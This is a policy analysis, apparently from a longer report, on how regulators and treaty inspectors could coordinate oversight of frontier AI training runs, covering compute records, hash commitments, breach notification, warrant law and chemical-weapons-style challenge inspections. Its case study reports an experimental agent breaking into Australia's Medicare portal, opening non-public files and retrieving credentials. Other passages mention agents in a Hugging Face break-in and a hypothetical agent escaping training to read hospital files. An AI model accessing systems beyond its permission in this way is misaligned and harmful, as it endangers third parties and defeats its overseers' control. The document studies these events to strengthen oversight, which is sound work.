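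Answers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. For example, a run's total training compute has 180 possible values from 10^25 up to 10^27 FLOP when rounded to two significant figures (90 for each factor of ten). Each yes-or-no question can halve the possibilities, so eight questions are enough to find the total (2^8 is 256). Four authorities could do this with two questions each if they took turns and shared the answers. The coordinator should therefore keep a list of the questions the lead has answered and review the whole list before approving another.

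### One compute record for everyone

One record that every authority reads would have saved the engineers in the Ireland and Ohio example from producing the March compute logs twice.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a record that could serve as a model, although they designed it to verify that companies are slowing their research. Each company would keep a database of all its chip time. For a research job, the entry would give:

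- the hours used and the type of chip
- the owner and the period
- the code and datasets
- links to any agents or other jobs that it started.

Every two weeks, the company would publish how it had divided its compute among research, customers and other uses. A third-party auditor would check the figures, and the company would list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

For inspections, the authorities could see different parts of the same database. All of them would see the totals for each site and week, but only the lead inspector would see the entries for individual jobs. The lead's specialists would follow the links to the code in the reading room.

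Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand a determined attempt to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, 6% of a month's chip time is 4.3 million chip-hours, enough for 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the earlier rate. A firm could hide more than half of the EU's threshold amount of training in that margin every month. The record can save a lot of repeated work, but at least one authority still has to compare it with the cloud company's bills.

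The Commission may already be able to require a live version. Its July regulation lets it set how, and for how long, firms must share information in real time, and it may first invite the firm to suggest alternatives. CCIA wanted this clause removed or, failing that, changed to require the Commission to consult the firm.

### Committing to records now and checking them later

A cryptographic commitment fixes a record today without revealing it. The daily hashes described earlier are a simple version, but a plain hash is unsafe for a record that somebody could guess. If a firm published the hash of its compute total, anyone could hash all 180 possible totals and see which one matched. The firm prevents this by adding a long random number before it computes the hash:

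commitment = hash(record + random number)

Later, the firm reveals the record and the random number, and the inspector repeats the calculation to check that the result is the same.

The firm can also commit to a whole log and later reveal a single entry. It hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. A log of about a million entries takes 20 rounds of pairing, because 2^20 is just over a million. To prove that an entry was in the log, the firm shows that entry, its random number and 20 other hashes, which total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The inspector learns nothing about the other entries.

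Shavit's scheme applies the same idea to a whole training run. The firm gives the inspector a hash of each snapshot of the weights and a hash of the matching training transcript. The two sides then use a secure system to check together that retraining from the transcript would have produced the snapshot. The inspector doesn't get a copy of the model, the data or the settings. One problem Shavit left open was how to do the joint check efficiently.

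The main benefit for authorities is that they can postpone arguing about secrecy. Ohio and the AI Office may take months to agree on a gateway, but if the firm committed to its logs during the run, they can still check whatever they eventually receive.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Sharing can also fail because nobody tells the authority that most needs to know. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. It got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not hear about it until September.

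| Date in Australia | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the fault, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
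| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

The dates come from the documents that Information Age examined. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* run from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in, to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap was 83 days.

OpenAI didn't know about the breach for most of that time. It found the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in. It then took 29 days to email Services Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive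 early in September, between the discovery and the email.

The notice was inaccurate despite the extra time. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In a statement on 28 September, which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company said the model had retrieved some credentials. It still reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

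A duty to tell affected foreign authorities would have shortened the gap by an amount that depends on when the clock starts.

| Duty | Latest date for the notice | Days after the breach | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 days of discovery | 27 August | 69 | 14 |
| Within 72 hours of discovery | 15 August | 57 | 26 |
| Within 24 hours of discovery | 13 August | 55 | 28 |
| Check each run's outside connections within 14 days, then report within 72 hours | 6 July | 17 | 66 |

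These figures assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. California already applies the 15-day deadline to reports of critical safety incidents, and the FRONTIER Act bill would set a 72-hour deadline, as Fist and colleagues explain. But California's reports go to a state office and the bill's would go to the US Commerce Department, so neither rule alone would get a warning to the Australian government.

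Moving from 15 days to 24 hours saves two weeks, while a duty to check the logs saves more than two months. The check would have to work, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. A firm could make the check manageable by starting with runs in which an agent sent commands to an outside system or got past an access control.

The duty should also specify who receives the notice. OpenAI's email went unread for about 36 hours because staff checked the inbox once a day, and the AI Safety Institute found out four days after the Signals Directorate did. Each country could publish one contact point with staff on call at all hours, which would have to alert the relevant agencies the same day. This would have helped here because OpenAI's models had also accessed systems at three other Australian bodies, two of them run by states. The firm should also send a copy of the notice to its home authority,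 which can check whether the firm has missed an affected country.

The first notice can be short, giving only the affected system, the time, how the agent got in, what it accessed or changed, and whether the vulnerability is still open. The firm can label unconfirmed details and send corrections later. OpenAI would then have had no reason to finish its investigation before sending the notice.

A developer can tell an authority about an incident without telling the public. The portal stayed online until 15 September, and an early announcement could have shown other attackers where to look. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's disclosure policy puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication. That delay is sensible for a blog post but not for a warning to the system's owner. Services Australia's security chief also wanted OpenAI to commit to publishing only by mutual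 agreement, which amounts to originator's consent.

Australia hasn't yet created such a duty. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review sets no start date. HeadTopics reports that national standards due by the end of the year are to specify how firms must notify the government, and that those that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

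That protection would give a firm a reason to report an incident that nobody else has noticed. Australia would have some means of enforcing the duty against OpenAI because the company is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. A country where a firm has no staff, buildings or customers would have to rely on the firm's home authority to pass on the warning.

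## When the inspected party is a private firm

Authorities that agree on notice, information sharing and a lead inspector can still lose in court, because a private developer has legal rights. It can demand a judge's approval before inspectors enter, respond to findings before it is fined, resist a second fine for the same conduct, and object when evidence from one case is used in another. If a coordination plan ignores these rights, the firm's lawyers may be able to delay an inspection until the training run has ended.

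### Entering a building in the United States

On 11 September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to search the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The company's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a warrant. The inspector did not, so Barlow refused to let him in.

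In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978), a majority of the US Supreme Court ruled for the business, holding that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. An inspector therefore generally needs a warrant or its equivalent if the owner refuses entry. But the court made this kind of warrant easy to get. The agency doesn't need evidence of a violation if it can show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often it wants to inspect each type of business.

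Random visits to training runs would fit this test. If a law authorised the inspections and the authority chose the dates at random, a judge could approve a visit without any accusation against the firm. But the application would have to describe the inspection plan. In Barlow's case, the government told the lower court that the visit was part of an inspection programme, but did not explain the programme or why it covered his company.

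The government also argued that a company could hide violations while the inspector went to court. The US Supreme Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. An AI authority that wants to see sandbox settings should apply for this kind of warrant, because the procedure that notifies the company is slow. The first court order reached Barlow 116 days after the inspector's visit, and an 87-day training run would have ended by then.

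The owner can see from the warrant what the inspectors may examine, and the inspectors aren't expected to go beyond it. For a joint visit, the warrant application should therefore cover every question in the shared plan and name everyone who will enter. If the warrant covers only network logs and Ohio's attorney general then asks for the reward code, the inspectors will need the firm's consent or another warrant.

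Officials who have no legal power to inspect can't get it from a warrant. California's SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a data centre, so there is no routine inspection for a judge to approve. Officials can still use what employees tell them, since the ruling doesn't stop staff from reporting what they see at work.

### Whether AI development is closely regulated

Some industries get less protection. In November 1982 police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law that let them inspect vehicle dismantlers without a warrant. Burger had neither the required licence nor a record of his stock, and the officers found stolen vehicles and parts. The US Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search because a business in a "closely regulated" industry has a weaker claim to privacy. Such an inspection has to meet three conditions:

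1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the rules to work.
3. The law makes inspections regular and limits their time, place and scope, so that it does the job of a warrant.

The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. An owner who refused risked arrest, six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. By five votes to four, the court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The majority found that hotels weren't a closely regulated industry. In 45 years the court had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. The majority reasoned that hotels aren't dangerous in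 themselves, even though criminals can misuse them.

AI developers could make the same argument, since most people use their models harmlessly. It would be less convincing after the Hugging Face break-in, in which no criminal customer told the agents to attack. The exception could still apply even though the industry is young, because the rules in Burger's case were also fairly recent.

Even so, AI development probably doesn't qualify today. Car junkyards were a new branch of a trade that New York had regulated for years, but AI did not grow out of any obvious regulated trade. American AI laws mostly require reports, and no statute sets out a regular programme of inspections, so AI development would fail the third condition however dangerous a court thought it was.

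The courts haven't been entirely consistent. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, read the hotel decision as restricting the exception, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a group that litigates for business, expected it to reach few new industries. But in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* a federal appeals court later upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business. New York's own courts rejected the *New York v. Burger* exception under the state constitution in 1992, so a state inspector there may need a warrant where a federal one would not.

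A planner should assume that the exception doesn't apply. This adds little work for the authorities, because an administrative subpoena is usually enough to obtain records. The official can issue it on a simple form without evidence of a violation, and the firm can ask a neutral decision-maker to cancel it before facing any penalty. The US Supreme Court has said that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may guard the records until the hearing. A preservation order and a hash of the files could protect training logs in much the same way.

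Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented in the hotel case, thought such procedures would be unworkable for the roughly 2,000 hotels in Los Angeles. His objection is weaker for the few companies that train the largest models. Delay is a bigger problem, because a three-week dispute over a subpoena would take up about a quarter of an 87-day run. Before the run starts, the authorities and the firm could agree on who will hear objections and how quickly.

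### Court approval in the EU

National judges have a smaller role in EU competition inspections. Under the 2003 competition regulation, the Commission orders the inspection. If national law requires a judge's permission for police help, the judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the planned force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask for explanations, but can't demand the Commission's file or rule that the inspection is unnecessary. Only the EU's courts can review whether the decision was lawful. But the Commission needs a national judge's approval before it enters a private home, including an employee's.

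The AI Act gives no right of entry for inspecting models, so no court has to approve one.

| Route | Who approves it | When the firm can object | What happens to surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administrative warrant | A judge, who needn't hear the firm first | After the judge issues it | It survives |
| US administrative subpoena | The authority itself | Before any penalty | It is lost, unless the authority secures the records |
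| EU competition inspection | The Commission, plus a national judge in some countries if police help is needed | Afterwards, in the EU's courts | It survives |
| AI Act request for access to a model | The Commission | In the EU's courts, and before any fine | It depends on the deadline for giving access |

If inspectors want to enter offices in Dublin and Ohio on the same morning, they must wait for the slower approval, so the lead inspector should apply for that one first.

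### Two fines for the same conduct

In July 2011 Belgium's postal regulator fined bpost, the national postal company, €2.3 million because it considered the company's new discounts discriminatory. In December 2012 the Belgian competition authority fined the company about €37.4 million for abusing a dominant position through the same discounts. Bpost argued that EU law bars authorities from punishing anyone twice for the same offence.

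In *bpost SA v Autorité belge de la concurrence* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained when this protection applies. There must be an earlier final decision on the merits, and both cases must concern the same facts, linked in time and space. Similar facts aren't enough, but it makes no difference that the two laws protect different interests. The protection covers an administrative fine if the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty makes it criminal in substance.

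The court still allowed a second punishment under certain conditions, which it summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022):

- Clear and precise rules let the firm predict which conduct could lead to two cases, and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities coordinate the cases sufficiently and bring them close together in time.
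- The total penalty matches the seriousness of the offences.

If the authorities don't meet these conditions, the second one breaks the law by bringing its case.

Suppose an AI agent escapes during training and opens patients' files at an Irish hospital. The Irish Data Protection Commission fines the developer for poor security, and the AI Office then fines it for failing to reduce systemic risk. The developer will say that both fines punish the same escape. A coordination agreement would help the AI Office defend the second fine if the authorities followed it and kept a dated record of their consultations. Without an agreement, the AI Office could lose a well-founded case because the two authorities had not consulted each other.

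The authorities should publish the agreement, because a firm can't use a private memo to predict how they will act. *Ne bis in idem the final word* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2022) makes a similar point about the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. It calls for clear rules on overlaps and a mechanism for allocating cases, and accepts that separate guidance could provide them.

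The agreement should also cover the size of the fines. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face fines of up to €900 million (3%) under the AI Act and €1.2 billion (4%) under the GDPR. The two authorities should discuss what total the conduct deserves before either announces a figure. Belgium's competition authority took the postal regulator's fine into account when it calculated its own.

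The European Commission could fine a firm within its own deadline but too long after the Irish fine to satisfy the Court of Justice. The July regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, as does an invitation to a structured dialogue, normally up to a maximum of ten years, so a fine in year nine could still be in time. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response* (2026) asked for these steps to pause the period instead.

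A failed case can also hinder other authorities. A Brussels court annulled the postal regulator's fine in 2016 because the discounts weren't discriminatory, and that final acquittal counted as an earlier decision. If one EU authority rushes a weak case and loses on the merits, the firm can cite the acquittal against the others.

The court decided a second case on the same day, about two German sugar producers. Germany's competition authority had fined one of them, Südzucker, €195.5 million in a decision that mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. The court held that Austria could still pursue the companies for harm in Austria if the German decision hadn't already dealt with that harm. National authorities that act against the same AI developer should therefore state which country's harm each decision covers.

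This protection applies only to final decisions within the EU, so a penalty in California wouldn't block one from the AI Office. But a firm can fairly complain if one jurisdiction punishes it for obeying an authority in another. CCIA Europe warned that switching off access logs for an evaluation could break duties that data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators enforce. Each authority in the agreement could promise not to penalise a firm for following another's written order.

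### The firm's chance to answer

Before it fines a model's provider, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft had proposed 14 days, while CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks, and up to two months for complex cases. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, excluding evidence annexes. A firm can request an extension before the deadline, but it must give reasons, and the Commission considers the effect on the investigation.

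These 21 days don't delay an inspection, because they come before a fine, not before a request for access. But they do affect how other authorities should use the findings. If the AI Office sends its preliminary findings to Ohio in the first week, the attorney general might cite them in a lawsuit before the firm can show, for example, that a log came from a different model. The lead inspector should mark such findings as unanswered, and other authorities should wait for the firm's reply before relying on them, except in an emergency.

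The regulation provides no similar hearing before an urgent order that keeps a model off the market. CCIA Europe had asked the Commission to drop that power, or at least to hear the provider and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, but neither change is in the final text.

A firm can object to an outside expert but can't veto the appointment. The European Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The regulation sets no deadline for objecting and doesn't say whether testing stops in the meantime. It also appears to cite the wrong paragraph when it describes the objection. When several authorities plan to use the same expert's results, the lead inspector should name the expert early and ask for objections within a few days, because a successful challenge later would undermine all their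 findings.

The firm could also object on grounds of proportionality. CCIA Europe maintains that access to a model should be a last resort and that the AI Office may request only strictly necessary data. If UK AISI has already tested a checkpoint and shared the results, the firm could say a second test is unnecessary. The AI Office should be ready to explain what the first test missed or why it needs an independent check.

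*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) relays a warning that safety institutes may be able to run tests requiring deep access and security clearance only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. Institutes would then need to recognise each other's results. UK AISI, for example, might be able to learn from such tests of an American model only by relying on the American institute's results, which makes it more important for UK AISI to see that institute's methods and evidence.

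### Evidence collected for another purpose

An inspection is easier to justify than a criminal search, so a firm will watch for prosecutors who use inspections to avoid the stricter rules. In the hotel case, the US Supreme Court noted that searches under the looser rules need a primary purpose other than general crime control. But in the junkyard case, the Court held that an inspection scheme remains lawful even if officers enforcing it find evidence of other crimes.

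If an inspector checking a sandbox finds a log of an intrusion into a bank's systems, the firm can't invalidate the whole inspection because the log is evidence of a crime. But if Arizona's criminal investigators had asked the inspector to look for that log, the firm could argue that the inspection was really a criminal search. Prosecutors should get their own warrant and take no part in planning the inspection. The lead inspector should also record the purpose of each request before anyone sees the results.

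Evidence that one authority collected lawfully may be useless to another. For example, a future AI law might let federal inspectors enter without a warrant, but New York's courts might not let state officials do the same. If several authorities will use one copy of the logs, the lead inspector should collect it under the strictest rule that any of them must follow, because getting an unnecessary warrant is much better than having a case collapse.

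If an AI agreement copies the purpose limits of EU competition law, an authority that wants a log for safety and consumer protection should state both purposes in its original request, if its powers cover them. Otherwise it may have to ask the firm for the same log again, and the system may have deleted it by then.

### What makes a firm comply

A private firm needs permission to sell its products and money to pay for its chips, so an authority can put pressure on it through licences, market access and fines.

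A licence would give the authority the most direct control and help it argue that AI development is closely regulated. The US Supreme Court said in Barlow's case that a company entering a licensed trade in effect accepts the inspections that come with it. An ordinary business licence wouldn't be enough. Otherwise every business in Los Angeles would count as closely regulated, since they all need one. No authority in the EU or the United States currently licenses training runs.

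The threat of losing the EU market works only on a developer that wants to sell there.

The maximum fine under the AI Act depends on a firm's turnover. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, the 87-day run on 100,000 chips costs about $417 million in chip time. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined more than twice that for refusing access. But a start-up with a turnover of €200 million and rich investors could train the same model, and its maximum fine would be €15 million. It might prefer to pay that rather than show inspectors a valuable training method. The coordination plan should therefore include a check on whether another authority can put more pressure on the particular firm.

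### The cloud company's records

A cloud company that rents chips to the developer has its own right to object when inspectors ask for its records. The registers in the Los Angeles case described guests, but the hotels owned them, and hotel operators brought the case. Google filed a brief supporting them, according to the US Supreme Court's report of the case. A cloud company's usage records are similar because they describe a customer but belong to the company.

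An authority may also lack the power to demand a cloud company's records. The AI Act lets the Commission request information from a model's provider, and a company that only rents out chips isn't the provider. The cloud company might hand over the records voluntarily, but its contract with the developer may forbid this. The contract may instead require it to warn the developer about any official request, which would make a surprise inspection impossible.

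The simplest solution is a clause in the rental contract, which the authorities could ask for in their agreement with the developer before the run. Under the clause, the cloud company would:

- keep bills and usage logs for the whole run and a year afterwards
- give them to named authorities on written request
- delay telling the developer about a request for a fixed period, such as seven days
- leave out other customers' data.

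The developer's consent would also protect the cloud company from a breach-of-contract claim. The cloud company may still not be neutral, since some cloud companies own part of a developer or train competing models. Inspectors should compare its bills with electricity records if the result matters.

The cloud company may still prefer a formal demand. Under the July regulation, anyone who volunteers documents for proceedings accepts that the European Commission may give the accused firm's side access to them under the confidentiality rules.

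### What parallel inspections cost

No one seems to have published an estimate of what it costs a developer when several authorities inspect the same run. An authority can answer complaints about the burden by saying that this cost is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. That is probably true for the largest runs, but an example shows where it fails.

Suppose four authorities each spend 400 inspector-days on a run, and the firm uses two days of staff time, at $3,000 a day, for each inspector-day. Coordination reduces the total from 1,600 inspector-days to 700, because one lead does a full inspection and the other three each recheck a quarter of it. All these figures are invented except the chip price, which is the earlier assumption.

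| | Four separate inspections | One lead and three partial checks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days | 1,600 | 700 |
| Firm's staff-days | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| Cost to the firm | $9.6 million | $4.2 million |
| Share of chip cost, run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP ($417 million) | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Share of chip cost, run of 10^25 FLOP ($13.9 million) | 69% | 30% |

For the larger run, money is a weak reason to refuse inspection, but staff time is a better one. An 87-day run has about 62 working days, so four separate inspections would occupy 52 people full-time, compared with 23 under coordination. The few people who know a run in detail are also the ones who would fix a dangerous fault. Stopping the chips matters too, because a one-day pause costs $4.8 million, more than all the staff time under coordination.

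For a run near the EU's threshold, the firm's complaint about cost is justified. Four full inspections would cost more than two-thirds as much as its chips, and even coordinated inspections would cost almost a third as much. The authorities should scale their work to the size and risk of the run. One inspection taking 50 inspector-days would cost this smaller developer about $300,000, or 2% of its chip bill.

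## When the inspected party is a state, or a firm inspected under a treaty

A court can force a company, but not a foreign government, to open its data centre. International inspectors can enter a country because it agreed in a treaty to admit them, and its government can still delay a visit or make it useless without openly refusing it. No treaty yet covers AI training runs, but chemical weapons inspectors have detailed rules for this problem, and American law shows how such rules work at privately owned sites.

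### What a state controls

A state controls who enters its territory, so under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends its list of inspectors to every member in advance. A state has 30 days to reject a name, and must give the remaining inspectors visas valid for at least two years. Once it knows an inspection is coming, it can't remove anyone from the team. An AI treaty would need the same arrangement, or inspectors could miss weeks of a training run while waiting for visas.

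The state also provides the escorts, the transport and often the interpreters. Like a firm, it can object that a document contains trade secrets, but it can also object that the document concerns national security, a claim inspectors have few ways to test.

Penalties for a state are political. OPCW members can suspend a state's rights under the convention, recommend joint measures against it and take a grave case to the United Nations Security Council. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its forces had used chemical weapons. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to punish either of them over a training run.

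A state can also leave the treaty. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared waste sites in North Korea. The government refused, and in March it announced it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal from the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, a state that gave notice on the first day of an 87-day run would still have to admit inspectors until the run ended. With a 30-day notice period, it could refuse them entry for the last eight weeks.

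*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists three kinds of inspection that need a state's approval: visits to data centres, chip plants and AI developers. Visits to developers would include interviews, audits of training records and possibly code reviews. Inspecting a single run could require approval from three governments if the data centre is in Ireland, the developer in California and the chip plant in Taiwan.

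If a state refuses inspection, other governments can still monitor it from outside by looking for heat on satellite images, studying customs records and large payments, estimating a site's electricity use and encouraging insiders to talk. Wasil and colleagues also describe how a state could evade each method, for example by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake or buying chips through shell companies. Outside monitoring is most useful for finding a hidden data centre. It reveals little about what a known developer is training or whether its sandbox works.

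### A challenge inspection, in order

Most chemical weapons inspections are routine visits to sites that a state has declared. But a member state that suspects another of a violation can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in that state's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse.

| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The OPCW confirms receipt within an hour | The requesting state names the country, the site and its concern |
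| Possible veto | 12 hours after the request | The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry | The OPCW tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| Exit records | From 12 hours after arrival | The state begins recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Perimeter | Within 24 hours of arrival | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
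| Transport | Within 36 hours of arrival | The state brings the team to the boundary |
| Negotiation | Up to 72 hours at the boundary | If the two sides can't agree, the state's version stands |
| Access | Within 108 hours of arrival | The team goes inside |
| Inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | The team examines the site under managed access |
| Departure | Preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing | The team reviews its findings with the state and leaves |
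| Reports | Preliminary: 72 hours after the team returns to its base. Draft final: 20 days after the inspection. Final: 30 days | Both states and the Council receive the preliminary and final reports |

The Council can stop an inspection only by a large majority of 31 votes, and neither of the two states involved may take part in the decision. The inspection therefore goes ahead if the Council is undecided, whereas in other regimes a majority has to approve an intrusive step.

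The state gains little except time by arguing over the perimeter. Its alternative boundary must include all of the area the other country asked about, and the state must still give inspectors access inside the original boundary. If the state uses every hour available, inspectors first step inside 120 hours (five days) after the notice.

Chemical production tends to leave traces at the plant, so a five-day delay doesn't necessarily ruin the inspection. The same delay could do much more harm at a data centre. In five days the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for notification. Staff could also repair the sandbox and delete its logs. Recording the traffic at the gate wouldn't help much, since the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

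An AI inspection treaty should therefore secure the records before the negotiations start, using the same daily hashes and preservation order as an ordinary inspection. The duty to preserve records should begin when the state receives notice, and the site should log what leaves over its network cables as well as through its gates.

### Managed access

Under managed access, the two sides agree on limits to what inspectors see, so that they can answer their question without learning the site's other secrets. At a chemical site, the state may put papers away, cover equipment, switch off computer screens or restrict sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them.

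If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. It may protect national security, but may not use this right to hide a violation. The final report records how much access and cooperation the state gave, so it includes any refusal even if the inspectors find no violation.

Scher and Thiergart discuss several methods that could serve the same purpose in a data centre.

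| What the state wants to protect | What it could offer | What inspectors could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the site | A count of the chips, and security cameras at the site | Whether declared chips have left |
| Code and data | Rerunning part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust | Whether the firm's record of the work is true |
| Model weights | Tests on hardware that hides each side's data from the other | How the model behaves |
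| Everything running on the chips | A cap on the data flowing between groups of chips | Whether the groups could train a large model together |

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now if they had access to the building. The trusted data centre doesn't exist, and current chips may not be secure enough to protect a test against a determined government.

The data cap is the closest to covering a machine with a sheet, because inspectors could check it without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The slow link can carry text to customers, but chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights, which are much larger.

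Suppose the cap is one gigabit a second. A group that produces a million word fragments a second, at four bytes each, would use about 3% of it. The gradients for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, would take up about two terabytes, so exchanging them once would take 16,000 seconds (nearly four and a half hours). Ten thousand exchanges would take about five years.

Engineers are finding ways to exchange gradients less often, which would weaken the cap. If they exchanged gradients once every hundred steps, the same 10,000 steps would need only 100 exchanges, which would take less than three weeks. Inspectors would have to lower the cap as methods improved, and eventually it would interfere with serving customers.

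### Why nobody has requested one

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, though the OPCW has practised them in exercises. When governments had serious suspicions, they chose other means. In Syria, the OPCW used a special fact-finding mission. In October 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states sent Russia formal questions that it had ten days to answer.

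A state that requests an inspection is publicly accusing another state, and it risks looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It may also have to reveal intelligence to identify the right building. The accused state can request an inspection in return, and the Council can consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the cost. The power to request these inspections has not been used, but it may still deter cheating, though we can't tell from the record how much.

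Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia avoided much of the diplomatic friction that inspection requests can cause. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's bases without alleging a violation, so requests became routine. Together they carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

An inspection quota has to match the number of sites, however. If a country had 20 large data centres and 18 visits a year were assigned at random, a given site would have about a 19% chance of at least one visit during an 87-day run. An AI treaty would therefore need a separate and much larger allowance for remote checks. It should also let the inspectorate start a challenge inspection itself, so that no government has to make the accusation.

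### When treaty inspectors visit a private firm

Private companies train most of the largest models, so the most likely case under an AI treaty is an international team inspecting a private data centre. The company hasn't signed the treaty, and the inspectors have power over it only through the host state's law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to name a national authority as its point of contact with the OPCW. In the United States, the State Department fills that role, while the Commerce Department handles inspections of industry. The national authority receives the OPCW's notice, passes it to the company, arranges escorts for the inspectors, and handles the legal steps needed for them to enter the site.

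The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 sets out the American procedure:

1. The government gives the owner written notice. For a routine inspection, this must happen within six hours of the OPCW's notice, or as soon as possible afterwards. For a challenge inspection, the government chooses when to tell the owner.
2. The government asks for consent. The owner can refuse for any reason or for none.
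3. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies to a magistrate judge for an administrative warrant.
4. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

The fourth step could block a challenge inspection. Another country's suspicion may rest on intercepted messages that it won't show to an American judge, and the judge can't find probable cause without evidence. The convention allows for this by requiring only the greatest access consistent with a state's constitutional duties on searches. The United States would then have to resolve the concern some other way. This is another reason for AI inspections to rely on random visits under a neutral plan, for which an administrative warrant should be enough.

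Congress let the president refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that might threaten national security, although the convention does not let a state refuse a challenge inspection. The Senate also approved the convention on condition that samples collected in the United States would not go to laboratories abroad. If an AI treaty had similar exceptions, inspectors might have to analyse all logs and checkpoints collected in the United States without taking them out of the country. Other states could claim the same exceptions, and the United States would have no good grounds to object.

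The penalties would also need updating. The act sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for a person who unlawfully blocks a chemical inspection. Pausing the 100,000-chip cluster costs $4.8 million a day at the earlier price, so a developer could find it much cheaper to obstruct the inspectors and pay the penalty.

The national authority helps the inspectors, but it belongs to a government that may want the company to succeed. It also learns of the visit before the company does, so an official who wants to help the company can warn it immediately. In Europe's nuclear inspections, Euratom reduces this problem because it is partly independent of national governments. An AI treaty could require the inspectorate to record when it sent each notice and when the company received it, and could place the officials who escort inspectors in a different department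 from the one that promotes the industry.

Domestic regulators also have an interest in the results. Suppose treaty inspectors visit the Ohio site to check its compute and notice a flaw in the sandbox. The treaty may cover only the compute, but Ohio's attorney general and the AI Office would want to know about the flaw. The treaty should include a gateway for sharing safety findings with domestic regulators from the start, since adding one later would need the consent of every member.

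### China and the American audit inspectors

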